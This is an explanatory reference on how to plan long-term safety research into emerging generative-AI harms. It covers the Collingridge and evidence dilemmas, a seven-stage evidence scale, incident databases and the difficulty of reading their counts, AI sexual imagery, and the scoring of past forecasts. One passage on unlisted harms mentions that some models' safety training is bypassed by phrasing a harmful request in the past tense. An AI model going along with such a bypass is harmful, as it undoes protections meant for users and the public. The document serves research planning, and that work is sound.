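# Anticipating Emerging Harms from Generative AI When Designing Long-Term Safety Research

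## Why safety research may have to start before a harm is visible

Generative AI learns patterns from many existing examples and uses them to produce new content, such as text, images, audio or computer code. Chatbots like ChatGPT are its most familiar form. Safety research on generative AI studies how these systems can harm people or institutions and how to prevent that harm. Some of this research responds to harm that has already happened. The rest addresses harm that researchers only expect, and it has to begin with little evidence because a usable answer can take years, while the systems change within months.

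A generative model is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. Developers do not write its abilities down as instructions. In the first stage of training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with real data (for a language model, its guess at the next word with the word that actually follows) and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. They cannot list in advance everything the finished model will be able to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes abilities that arise unexpectedly during training and counts at least 700 million weekly users of leading systems.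 A new ability, and a new way of doing harm with it, can therefore reach a very large number of people before anyone has studied it.

### Harm, risk, hazard and incident

Harm is actual damage, such as an injury, stolen money or a violated right. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has proposed two further terms for events, which its paper *Name it to tame it* explains. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The definition covers injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event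 or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so.

Suppose a clinic's chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of a drug. The error is a hazard if the pharmacist notices it, but an incident if the patient takes the dose and falls ill, and the illness is the harm. To use invented numbers, if the chatbot gives dosing advice 2 million times a year and one answer in 100,000 is both dangerous and unnoticed, the clinic should expect 20 poisonings a year. The risk combines that figure with how ill the patients become.

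This vocabulary works well for events with a date and a victim but poorly for systemic harm, which spreads through institutions or society and can't be traced to one event. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. If that happened slowly across a whole profession, there might be no single incident to report, and so no entry in an incident database.

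A documented harm has already occurred, and there is public evidence of both the damage and AI's part in it. An emerging harm is tied to new AI capabilities or uses, and people either only expect it or have just begun to document it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The difficulty of acting on emerging harms is older than AI. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that society can steer a technology most easily early on, when people know too little about its effects to justify intervening. By the time the effects are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". One of his examples was the car, whose design would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have predicted what cars would do to city air. In the 1950s, when the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit identified car exhaust as a source of Los Angeles smog, millions of drivers and several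 industries already depended on the car as it was.

The dilemma has two causes. Many effects of a technology become known late because they appear only once people use it at scale and change their habits around it. The technology also becomes harder to control because people who profit from it or depend on it resist changes to it.

Some regulation of technology has worked, which the argument in its starkest form would rule out. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the tension is real but greater in some cases than in others. Regulators coped well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. Even a radically new engine, for example, burns fuel and emits gases that chemists understand. Regulators also coped with nuclear power and civil aviation, where a limited number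 of competent organisations run the systems and can build in several layers of protection. They struggled with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many different things. The article puts artificial intelligence in this last group.

Some harms from generative AI are easier to understand than others. Banks and police already know a good deal about how scams work, and much of that knowledge applies when a chatbot writes the scam. It is much less clear how years of conversation with an artificial companion affect a lonely person, because the mechanism is unfamiliar and depends on human behaviour. Starting research early is most valuable in cases like this, where researchers cannot draw on an existing explanation or remedy.

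Collingridge's own answer to his dilemma was to make decisions that people can correct, rather than to seek better forecasts. He recommended keeping several options open, moving in small steps, preferring technologies that tolerate mistakes, and choosing the option with low fixed costs when the cost of correcting an error is unknown. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this answer. It is a serious objection to anticipatory research, because if foresight is as poor as he thought, perhaps the effort should go into making mistakes easier to correct.

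The objection is reasonable, but correcting a mistake also depends on research. Somebody has to detect the mistake, which requires a way of measuring it, and then find a remedy that works. Both the measure and the remedy take time to develop. Collingridge's advice does apply to the research programme itself, which can begin with cheap projects and avoid relying entirely on one forecast. His advice is less useful for deciding whom to consult. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to determine who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would gain any influence over it.

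### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call AI policy's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects is slow to emerge and hard to assess, so policymakers must either act early on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence while harm may spread.

Part of the delay comes from the limits of testing before release. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm and empathetic. The tuning made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as the more reliable versions, so a developer who looked only at benchmarks would have missed the problem. Developers also keep much of what they know about training data and internal tests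 to themselves, so outsiders often start even later.

Acting too early can also produce rules that are ineffective, unnecessary or harmful, and such rules can become entrenched. Some current rules, for example, impose extra requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. That amount was a sensible proxy for capability when the rules were written. Developers have since learned to improve results by letting a model use more computing power while it answers, so a model can now become more capable without any increase in the computing power used to train it.

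Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, put more weight on the danger of waiting. They note that in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, calls for "evidence-based" policy served to delay regulation and protect industry. They conclude that AI regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and deliberate about risks. These examples are a fair warning that people who ask for more proof may be protecting an industry, but both were chosen from cases in which the suspected harm turned out to be real. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes two cases in which the feared harm did not occur. In the 1970s scientists paused early recombinant DNA experiments for fear of a biological catastrophe, and later some physicists worried that new particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Experts assessed both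 dangers, the work went ahead, and no catastrophe followed. The article adds that this may show good judgement or simply luck.

Researchers and policymakers may disagree about what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that it includes theory, modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as observed harm, and notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. The principle is sound, but nuclear weapons are a favourable example because physicists had a precise theory of the explosion. There is no comparable theory of how millions of people will use a new chatbot, so predictions about that deserve much less confidence.

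Weaker evidence can justify studying a suspected harm than would justify regulating it, because the losses from starting a study too soon are usually smaller and easier to reverse than those from a bad law. A premature study uses up money and the time of scarce researchers, and it may introduce a poor measure that later researchers adopt, but it doesn't legally bind anyone.

### Lead time

AI companions, apps that simulate a personal relationship, may leave some users more isolated. Bengio and colleagues report that tens of millions of people use such apps and that a small share of these users show increased loneliness and less social contact. The timeline below illustrates lead time, the time between starting research and having its results in use, for a project on this problem that starts in January 2027. All durations are invented.

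| Stage | What the researchers do | Invented duration | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Decide what counts as harmful dependence, and in whom | 6 months | Mid-2027 |
| Measurement | Build a questionnaire and follow users for a year | 18 months | End of 2028 |
| Method development | Design changes to the app and test whether they help | 18 months | Mid-2030 |
| Adoption | Persuade developers or regulators to put the changes into use | 18 months | End of 2031 |

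The whole process takes five years. More money would speed up some of it, but a study that follows people for a year will still take at least a year.

Now suppose the funder waits two years for clearer cases, and what researchers learn from them makes the definition stage unnecessary and cuts six months from measurement. The project would then start in January 2029, take four years and deliver at the end of 2032, so protection would arrive one year later than it would have without the wait. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how fast the harm grows in the meantime and on how likely the early project was to study the wrong thing.

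Policymakers can take longer to take up a finding than scientists took to establish it, so a research plan that ends at publication can leave out the longest stage. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, climate change reached the policy agenda two to three decades after scientists had validated its potential importance. The delay is not always that long, since smog and the thinning of the ozone layer became political issues quickly once scientists had described the mechanism.

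A long lead time also means that AI products will change before the research can be used. The companion app that researchers study in 2028 will not be the one on sale in 2031. Findings about one model's quirks may be worthless by then, but findings about what makes people dependent are more likely to last. Research that starts early is therefore better aimed at questions that don't depend on a particular system.

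"Long-term" can describe the research, the harm, or both. A ten-year study of people who use chatbots today is long-term research on a present harm, while a two-week test for early signs of an ability that might become dangerous in 2040 is short-term research on a distant one. Work on how to supervise systems far more capable than any that exist may be long-term in both senses. Longer research must start earlier, and the evidence available at that point is likely to be weaker when the harm is more distant.

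Distant harms may also get less attention than they deserve. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* that futures research on how people interact with computers rarely covers horizons of 10 to 50 years. They cite psychological findings that people undervalue distant outcomes, neglect rare catastrophes and think more abstractly about anything remote, which hides the chains of cause and effect that a researcher would need to study.

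### Three kinds of ignorance

Starting before a harm is visible can mean three different things, depending on what is missing.

Researchers sometimes know that a harm exists without knowing how large it is. Criminals use generative AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images. Bengio and colleagues call such harms well documented, but say that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain limited. Because these harms already happen, researchers don't need scenarios to show that they are possible. It is more useful to grade the evidence, to see what the known cases establish, and to estimate a range for how common and how serious the harms are.

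Other harms are conceivable but have not yet been seen. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The concern was based on what the models could do in tests, and it remained unclear how far the difficulty of obtaining materials would still stop an attacker. Researchers address this kind of ignorance by building scenarios that set out the steps from an AI system to the damage. They test current systems to see which steps are already possible, and they estimate how likely the whole path is.

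Other harms are not yet on anyone's list. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, seemed harmless until the 1970s, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland discovered that chlorine from them destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. A survey of experts ten years earlier could hardly have estimated the probability of this danger, because nobody knew to ask about it. In a smaller example from AI, researchers found that they could get past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense, a weakness that a tester would look for only after thinking of it. Researchers can find some unlisted harms by regularly scanning many sources and deliberately trying to imagine what current lists omit, but they can't tell how many remain.

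A harm can go from possible to documented quickly. Reports of attackers using AI in real cyberattacks became more frequent and more detailed between the first *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. A researcher still asking by then whether such attacks could happen would have been working on a question that had already been answered.

### The order of the work

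Planning starts with the harms already under discussion. The planner grades the evidence for each one to separate documented harms from conjecture, then compares past forecasts with what happened to get some idea of how far to trust the conjecture. The planner can then look for harms missing from the list and build scenarios for those that seem worth pursuing.

Planners estimate likelihood, severity and timing after they have written the scenarios, because a probability has to refer to something definite. They then test present systems, and a surprising result may lead them to change an estimate or discard a scenario. Choosing among projects makes sense only after these tests, and depends partly on the latest date on which each project could start and still deliver in time. The last task is to write the agenda and revise it, deciding in advance which observations will trigger a review or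 a change of course.

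## Judging how far a harm has moved from speculation to documentation

A harm that researchers have produced once in a laboratory calls for different work from one that has already hurt thousands of people. The common division of suspected harms into real and hypothetical is too coarse for planning research, so this reference uses its own seven-stage scale, shown below. The scale has no official standing.

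| Stage | Evidence that suffices | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Argued possibility | A stated chain of steps from an AI ability to the damage, with no step that contradicts known facts | A feared outcome with no route to it |
| 2. Laboratory demonstration | A harmful ability or behaviour that researchers produce under conditions others can repeat | One striking output that nobody can reproduce |
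| 3. Capability in available systems | The same result from a product or model that the likely attacker or victim can actually use | A result from a model that only its developer can use |
| 4. First real case | A dated event with an identifiable victim, real damage and evidence of AI's part in it | A near miss, an unchecked allegation, or a safety test that reached the news |
| 5. Repeated cases | Several separately verified cases with different victims | Many articles about one event |
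| 6. Measured prevalence | An estimate of how many people in a defined population suffered the harm in a defined period | A total of news reports |
| 7. Measured effect of AI | A comparison that shows how much of the harm would not have occurred without AI | High prevalence, or a correlation between AI use and harm |

A harm becomes documented at stage 4. An emerging harm can be anywhere from stage 1 to the first few cases of stage 5.

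Each grade applies to one precise claim. The claim that criminals use cloned voices to steal money is at stage 5, but the claim that cloned voices have increased the total amount stolen from older people stays lower on the scale until somebody compares losses with and without the technology. A grade doesn't measure how severe or likely a harm is, so a harm at stage 1 may deserve more research than one at stage 6.

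The boundary between stages 2 and 3 depends on who can reproduce the result. If a developer finds a dangerous ability in a model it has not released, the finding stays at stage 2. If anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, a test without safeguards is fair evidence for stage 3, because an attacker can do the same.

At stage 4, AI's part in the damage is often harder to establish than the damage itself. In 2024 the press reported that a fourteen-year-old had died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers artificial personalities to talk to. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI incidents involving children, records the harm as loss of life and the main failure as a design that encourages overreliance. The death and the conversations are documented, but how far the chatbot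 contributed is less certain because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A planner should therefore grade the claim that the harm occurred separately from the claim that the chatbot contributed to it.

Stage 7 requires an explicit comparison with what would have happened without AI, and the result can depend heavily on what AI changed. Suppose scammers make 10,000 calls with cloned voices and fool 3% of the people they call, or 300 victims. If an ordinary impersonator would have fooled 2%, the same calls would have produced 200 victims, and the cloned voice accounts for the other 100. But if AI also made the calls so cheap that the scammers could double their number from 5,000, there would have been only 100 victims without AI, and AI accounts for 200. Both cases would be reported as 300 "AI scams", so that figure alone doesn't show how many victims AI added.

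Harms do not have to pass through the stages in order. A harm can go straight from a product on sale to real victims if nobody thought to test for it first. A slow harm, such as a gradual loss of skill across a profession, may reach stage 6 through repeated tests without an identifiable first case. The absence of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence against a slow harm, but stronger evidence against a dramatic one, such as chatbots regularly causing explosions in chemical plants, which journalists would probably notice.

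### How incident databases collect and classify cases

Much of the public evidence for stages 4 and 5 comes from collections of news reports. The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts submissions from the public, and human editors decide what to include. It counts alleged harms and near misses as incidents, as well as actual damage, so an entry alone doesn't put a harm at stage 4. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 1,460 incidents there in the first half of 2026. They also report that 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or 84%. The size of the database therefore depends a good deal on how much time a small group can spare.

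The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects and classifies news reports automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its data come from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the monitor, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, many times the AIID's total.

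The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) takes all its cases from the AIID. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model processes the AIID's reports and rates each incident for 13 types of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. One incident can count under several types, and "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. MIT reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, and advises readers to treat trends as indicative.

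A trend that appears in both the AIID and the MIT tracker counts as only one piece of evidence. The OECD monitor is only partly independent of them, because it probably draws on much of the same news as the AIID.

A harm must get through six filters to appear in any of these databases, a process Mengesha and colleagues describe as a funnel. Someone must notice the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it, and get the record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. A shocking answer from a chatbot in the United States gets through easily once it spreads on social media. Harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never get through, even if it affects far more people.

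The losses multiply. Suppose, with invented rates, that each of the six filters passes 90% of one kind of harm but only 30% of another. About 53% of the first kind would reach the database (0.9 to the sixth power), but only 0.07% of the second (0.3 to the sixth power). If the database held 500 cases of the first and one of the second, the best guess would be that the second was more common, with about 1,370 real cases compared with 940 of the first.

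Legal reporting duties will not fill these gaps soon. The European Union's AI Act provides for serious incidents to be reported to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that no authority has a mandate to combine or publish these reports. California's law and New York's, which starts in 2027, cover only a few developers and the most extreme events.

### What 499 generative AI incidents contain

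The databases cover all kinds of AI, from face recognition to self-driving cars. To study generative AI alone, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined the AIID with AIAAIC, a similar repository whose entries are also manually reviewed, and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. They left out the OECD monitor because it selects incidents automatically and uses a broader definition. Two of the researchers coded each incident by hand for the type of output, who suffered, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed.

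Harm to autonomy was the largest category, with 178 cases. Here it mostly means impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. Political and economic harms followed with 106, of which 95 were political manipulation or interference. Physical harm accounted for only nine cases. In 301 of the 499 incidents, something went wrong in how people used the system, and 198 involved malicious use. Hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, contributed to 56 incidents.

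Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a deepfake (a fake image, video or recording of a real person). Research that tests only a model's responses to its user would therefore miss most of these cases.

Only some of the 499 incidents are documented harms in the sense of stage 4. When a report did not establish whether anyone had suffered, Li and colleagues coded the worst plausible outcome. In one case a chatbot convinced its user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as though the decision had been wrong. They warn that sensational events probably get too much coverage and that harms without a single triggering event rarely appear. Job loss, addiction and over-reliance each occur once in the dataset. Those figures reflect how reporters and editors select cases at least as much as how often the harms occur. This also limits what can be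 learned by comparing experts' past worries with the incident record.

### Why a rising count is hard to read

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical review, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, both from the AIID. The previous year's edition gave 149 for 2023, as cited in Williams and Scurrell's *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). The count therefore grew by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. Williams and Scurrell interpret the rise as a sign that the gap between the pace of deployment and the capacity to assure safety is widening. That may be true, but the counts alone can't establish it.

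The number of recorded incidents is the product of four quantities: the amount of AI use, the average number of harms per use, the share of harms that reach the database, and the average number of entries per recorded harm. The table shows four hypothetical explanations for the same rise in recorded incidents. Each figure is the 2025 value divided by the 2023 value.

| Explanation | Use | Harm per use | Share of harms recorded | Entries per recorded harm | Recorded incidents |
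|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More dangerous systems | 1 | 2.43 | 1 | 1 | 2.43 |
| More use | 2.43 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.43 |
| More reporting | 1 | 1 | 2.43 | 1 | 2.43 |
| A mixture | 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.125 | 2.43 |

In the mixture, total harm rises by 80% even though each use of AI becomes 40% safer. A researcher deciding whether to work on safeguards would want to know which row is closest to the truth.

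Reporting can change without any change in harm. A journalist who has covered one chatbot lawsuit will recognise the next one, and a contributor to the AI Incident Database can add dozens of old cases in a month. In September 2026 the database gained an entry about a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reader system to monitor his estranged wife, though a local television station had reported his arrest in October 2022. Stanford HAI warns that totals for past years keep changing because of late additions like this. A fair comparison between years uses counts taken the same length of time after each year ended, since otherwise the older year has had longer to accumulate entries.

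Definitions have an even larger effect on incident counts. The OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, according to Stanford HAI, which is more than the AIID recorded in all of 2025. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a method that the monitor used only until November 2024, so a comparison across that date may partly measure the change of method. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks each theme's share of coverage, which can fall while the theme's incidents increase if other themes grow faster.

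Duplicates are a particular problem in the automatic monitor. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it can count a lawsuit that makes headlines in March and again in June as two incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases in the United States in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

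The AIID gave a different result, with 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some entries describe whole groups of people rather than single events, such as one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. When the researchers estimated the number of harms behind the entries, the total went from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two of these group entries.

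To account for growing use, Mengesha and colleagues then estimated how many conversations in the United States involved a user seeking support about self-harm or suicidal thoughts. They took OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to estimated user numbers for all the main chatbots. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They used OpenAI's tests of successive models to estimate how often the chatbot responded badly, which gave 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses therefore rose by about two thirds, while their share of these conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

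The direction of this result is more believable than its size. OpenAI ran its tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary ones may be much lower, and other companies' chatbots may behave differently. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in their estimates, they gave a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen, and a 32% probability that the data couldn't support any classification. The calculation also counts bad responses, not injuries, so it doesn't show whether those responses harmed anyone. Even so, it is a better basis for choosing research than the rise from 8 entries to 77.

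Surveys avoid some of the problems of news-based counts. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that a fairly stable minority of organisations had more incidents, though they may also have become better at noticing them.

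### AI-generated sexual imagery on the scale

Sexual imagery made with AI, including fake nudes of adults and abuse imagery of children, is among the better-documented harms. Ordinary people can use systems that produce it, which satisfies stage 3. "Nudification" applications turn a normal photograph into a fake nude. In the incidents where Li and colleagues could identify the tool, it was built on an image generator that anyone can download, such as Stable Diffusion. A developer cannot recall such a model once people have copies. Jiao and colleagues cite repeated findings, in research from 2023, that users of openly released models were generating sexual abuse images of children.

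In a well-documented early case from 2023, secondary-school students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial nudification app on ordinary photographs of female classmates. The resulting images spread through the students' messaging groups. This case meets the stage 4 conditions because the victims, the damage and the tool are all known. The girls had never used the app, so no safeguard that depended on their own behaviour could have protected them.

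Repeated cases, the evidence for stage 5, are easy to find. Li and colleagues counted 46 cases of sexualisation among their 499 incidents, and more have appeared since. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database listed the arrest of a man in Vero Beach, Florida, who police allege created and distributed sexual images of women without their consent, some of them made from photographs on social media. An arrest is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint, but the entry remains an allegation until a court has ruled.

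Jiao and colleagues assembled the largest collection on children, with 1,331 incidents in which a person under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. After duplicates were removed, 1,143 of these came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Sexualisation was the main individual harm in 316 incidents and sexual exploitation in 131, together about a third of the total. Psychological harms accounted for 409, including 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm.

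These figures show that the harm recurs, but not how common it is. About 86% of the incidents come from the automatic monitor, and although the researchers removed duplicates, they warn that a single product can generate many entries and that related events may appear separately. The collection also extends well beyond generative AI, to cases such as a school's weapons detector that mistook a bag of chips for a gun and recommendation algorithms that showed teenagers material about suicide. The reports are mostly in English, and none contains a child's own account. Jiao and colleagues add that dependency and subtle persuasion build up in private and rarely produce an event to report, so the prominence of sexualisation in the data does not prove that it is the larger problem.

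Their findings about causes need even more caution. Among the 447 sexual cases, the most common primary failure was a breach of the setting's norms, with 138 incidents compared with 100 for malicious use. The researchers conclude that controls on misuse alone would miss most of the cases. However, their coders agreed only moderately about failures (0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.80 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions), and they found it especially hard to distinguish neighbouring categories. The difference between 138 and 100 is therefore too uncertain for a funder to use as the basis for choosing between two research programmes.

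Stage 6 needs systematic data on prevalence, which Bengio and colleagues found to be limited. For a harm this widespread, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from platforms instead of incident reports. To use invented numbers, if 60 of 2,000 randomly chosen pupils said that somebody had made a fake nude of them, the estimate would be 3%, with a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. It would probably be too low, since some victims never find out and others won't say so. Asking the same question every year could still show whether the problem was growing, if pupils' willingness to answer stayed about the same.

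Reports to hotlines and the police help find victims but are a poor measure of prevalence. If a large platform starts scanning uploads automatically, reports can multiply in a month with no change in what people make. One report may contain a single picture or thousands, and an investigator may be unable to tell whether an image is synthetic.

Stage 7 concerns how much abuse there would have been without AI, not whether AI helped produce the synthetic images, which is obvious. Some offenders would have edited photographs by hand, which takes skill and time, and others would have done nothing. Researchers could compare schools before and after a popular application became unavailable, or track reports of all image abuse, synthetic and otherwise, to see whether the total rises or one kind replaces another. The answer affects the choice of remedy, since blocking the applications would achieve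 little if most offenders returned to older methods.

### Harms in the International AI Safety Report 2026

Scams, blackmail and cyberattacks that use AI are at stage 5, like sexual imagery, judging by the evidence that Bengio and colleagues report. Measuring these harms better will be difficult. Mengesha and colleagues tried to establish trends for cyberattacks and deepfake scams but found both unclassifiable, partly because attackers don't declare what they do and failed attacks go unreported.

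The evidence on AI companions is harder to grade. The findings on loneliness among users seem to show how common the harm is, but lonely people may also be more likely to seek out a companion. Until a study separates these explanations, only the loneliness is documented, not the app's contribution to it. The early evidence on critical thinking is weaker still, because it does not establish how many people have lost any skill that matters in their work.

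Biological weapons are the most uncertain of these cases because the developers' tests provide evidence about a capability, not an attack. Waiting for stage 4 would be irresponsible, so researchers have to learn what they can from safer substitutes, such as trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without a model's help.

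## Checking past forecasts against what happened

Many of the harms on the list are still conjecture even after a planner has graded the evidence. Past warnings about AI give some idea of how far to trust such conjecture, because enough time has passed to compare several of them with what happened. The comparison is difficult because many warnings were vague and people tend to remember only the striking ones.

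### How to score an old warning

The scorer starts with the original text, because later summaries often make a warning sound more precise than it was. The scorer records the date, the mechanism (who does what to whom, and how), the scale and the timing, leaving blank anything the author did not commit to. Ideally, the scorer writes down what would count as right or wrong before looking up what happened, then judges mechanism, scale and timing separately.

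Suppose an analyst warned in 2020 that by 2025 criminals would use chatbots to pose as banks and take €100 million a year from pensioners in one country. By 2025 the police have confirmed such frauds, but the losses are €8 million a year and most of the criminals pose as grandchildren. The analyst got the timing right and foresaw that criminals would use chatbots to impersonate others, but overestimated the losses more than twelvefold and was mostly wrong about whom they would impersonate. Scoring the forecast simply as "right" would hide this last error, which matters most to a researcher because a programme to help pensioners verify calls from banks would have protected few of the victims.

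Forecasters commonly use the Brier score to check predictions that gave a probability. The score is the average, over all the forecasts, of the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If three of ten feared harms occur, a forecaster who gave each of them a 30% chance scores 0.21, while one who gave each of them 90% scores 0.57, despite correctly predicting the three that occurred.

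Most warnings about AI don't include probabilities. No later event could disprove the claim that criminals "could" use a model for fraud, so the claim is an item on a list of possible harms rather than a forecast. A reviewer can still check whether the list included the harms that later occurred, and how prominently.

A warning may also prevent the harm it describes. If a company withholds a model and no harm follows, the outcome looks the same as if the model had been harmless. Researchers can partly address this by looking for a comparable case without the precaution, such as a similar model that somebody else released.

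### Three warnings from 2018 to 2021

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., February 2018) describes how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. It covers technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, a period that ended in early 2023. Brundage, Avin and colleagues said their scenarios were not definitive forecasts, so it would be unfair to count each one as a prediction.

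Their main argument was that AI could do the skilled work that limits targeted scams. A phishing email, which tricks people into giving away money or passwords, can go to thousands of people but fools few of them. A "spear phishing" email works much better, but the attacker has to research one person's life and write an email specifically for that person. If AI did the research and writing, attackers could send convincing emails to many people. They might not even need to speak the victim's language.

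This mechanism has held up well. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network that often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, replying to their social media posts about golf. The scammers used ChatGPT to write messages that might seem more engaging and less obviously written by non-native speakers. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that other accounts OpenAI banned had posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials.

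The timing is harder to judge, because these reports came out well after the five years had ended. At least one probable case occurred within that period. In 2019 fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice and persuaded the head of a British energy company to transfer €220,000, as *The Wall Street Journal* reported that August. The company's insurer said they had used AI. Brundage and colleagues had foreseen that victims would often be unable to tell whether AI, simpler software or a person was responsible. They cited a 2017 survey in which 62% of attendees at a security conference expected attackers to use AI within twelve months. Scoring that forecast properly requires a rule for what counts as an AI attack and a way to detect one.

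The forecasts were less accurate about the victims. The fake-video scenario involves state leaders, but many documented victims of fake images are schoolgirls and other private people. In another scenario, a bomb inside a cleaning robot kills a finance minister, and no known attack resembles this.

A year later, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). OpenAI did not yet release the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake content, and automate spam and phishing. It released a much smaller version instead. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reported that many academics who worked on language thought the model was nothing special and complained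 that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019, and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that they had found minimal evidence of misuse by then. They had monitored forums where people organised disinformation and abuse, and saw some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no working tools. The talk seemed to follow media coverage and had declined by mid-May. They could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals nearly as well.

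The delay probably does not explain the lack of misuse, at least among less skilled people, because students had already published a similar model. The warning was too early for GPT-2, but the critics were right only about the immediate danger, since scammers took up later models of the same kind. Solaiman and colleagues came close to explaining the gap when they wrote that a simple public interface could let unskilled people misuse language models, and that nobody could say when this would happen. ChatGPT, which needs no programming skill, appeared three years later.

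OpenAI could compare its fears with real use after June 2020, when it began to offer GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through a service it could monitor. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse GPT-3, often for purposes it had not expected or had thought would be rare. Examples include spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. Spam had been on the 2019 list, so the list was a better forecast than the priorities OpenAI drew from it.

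OpenAI worried about long misleading articles because people had written them by hand in earlier influence campaigns, so it limited the length of its model's answers. A pilot study showed that the limits made little difference to violations of OpenAI's rules. The company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content, which the limits did not prevent, might be the greater risk.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) covered a wider range of risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, listing 21 in six areas. They did the work between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, so it is fairer to judge their forecasts by what people knew then than by what people knew when the paper was published in December. They also marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", which makes their paper easier to check than most.

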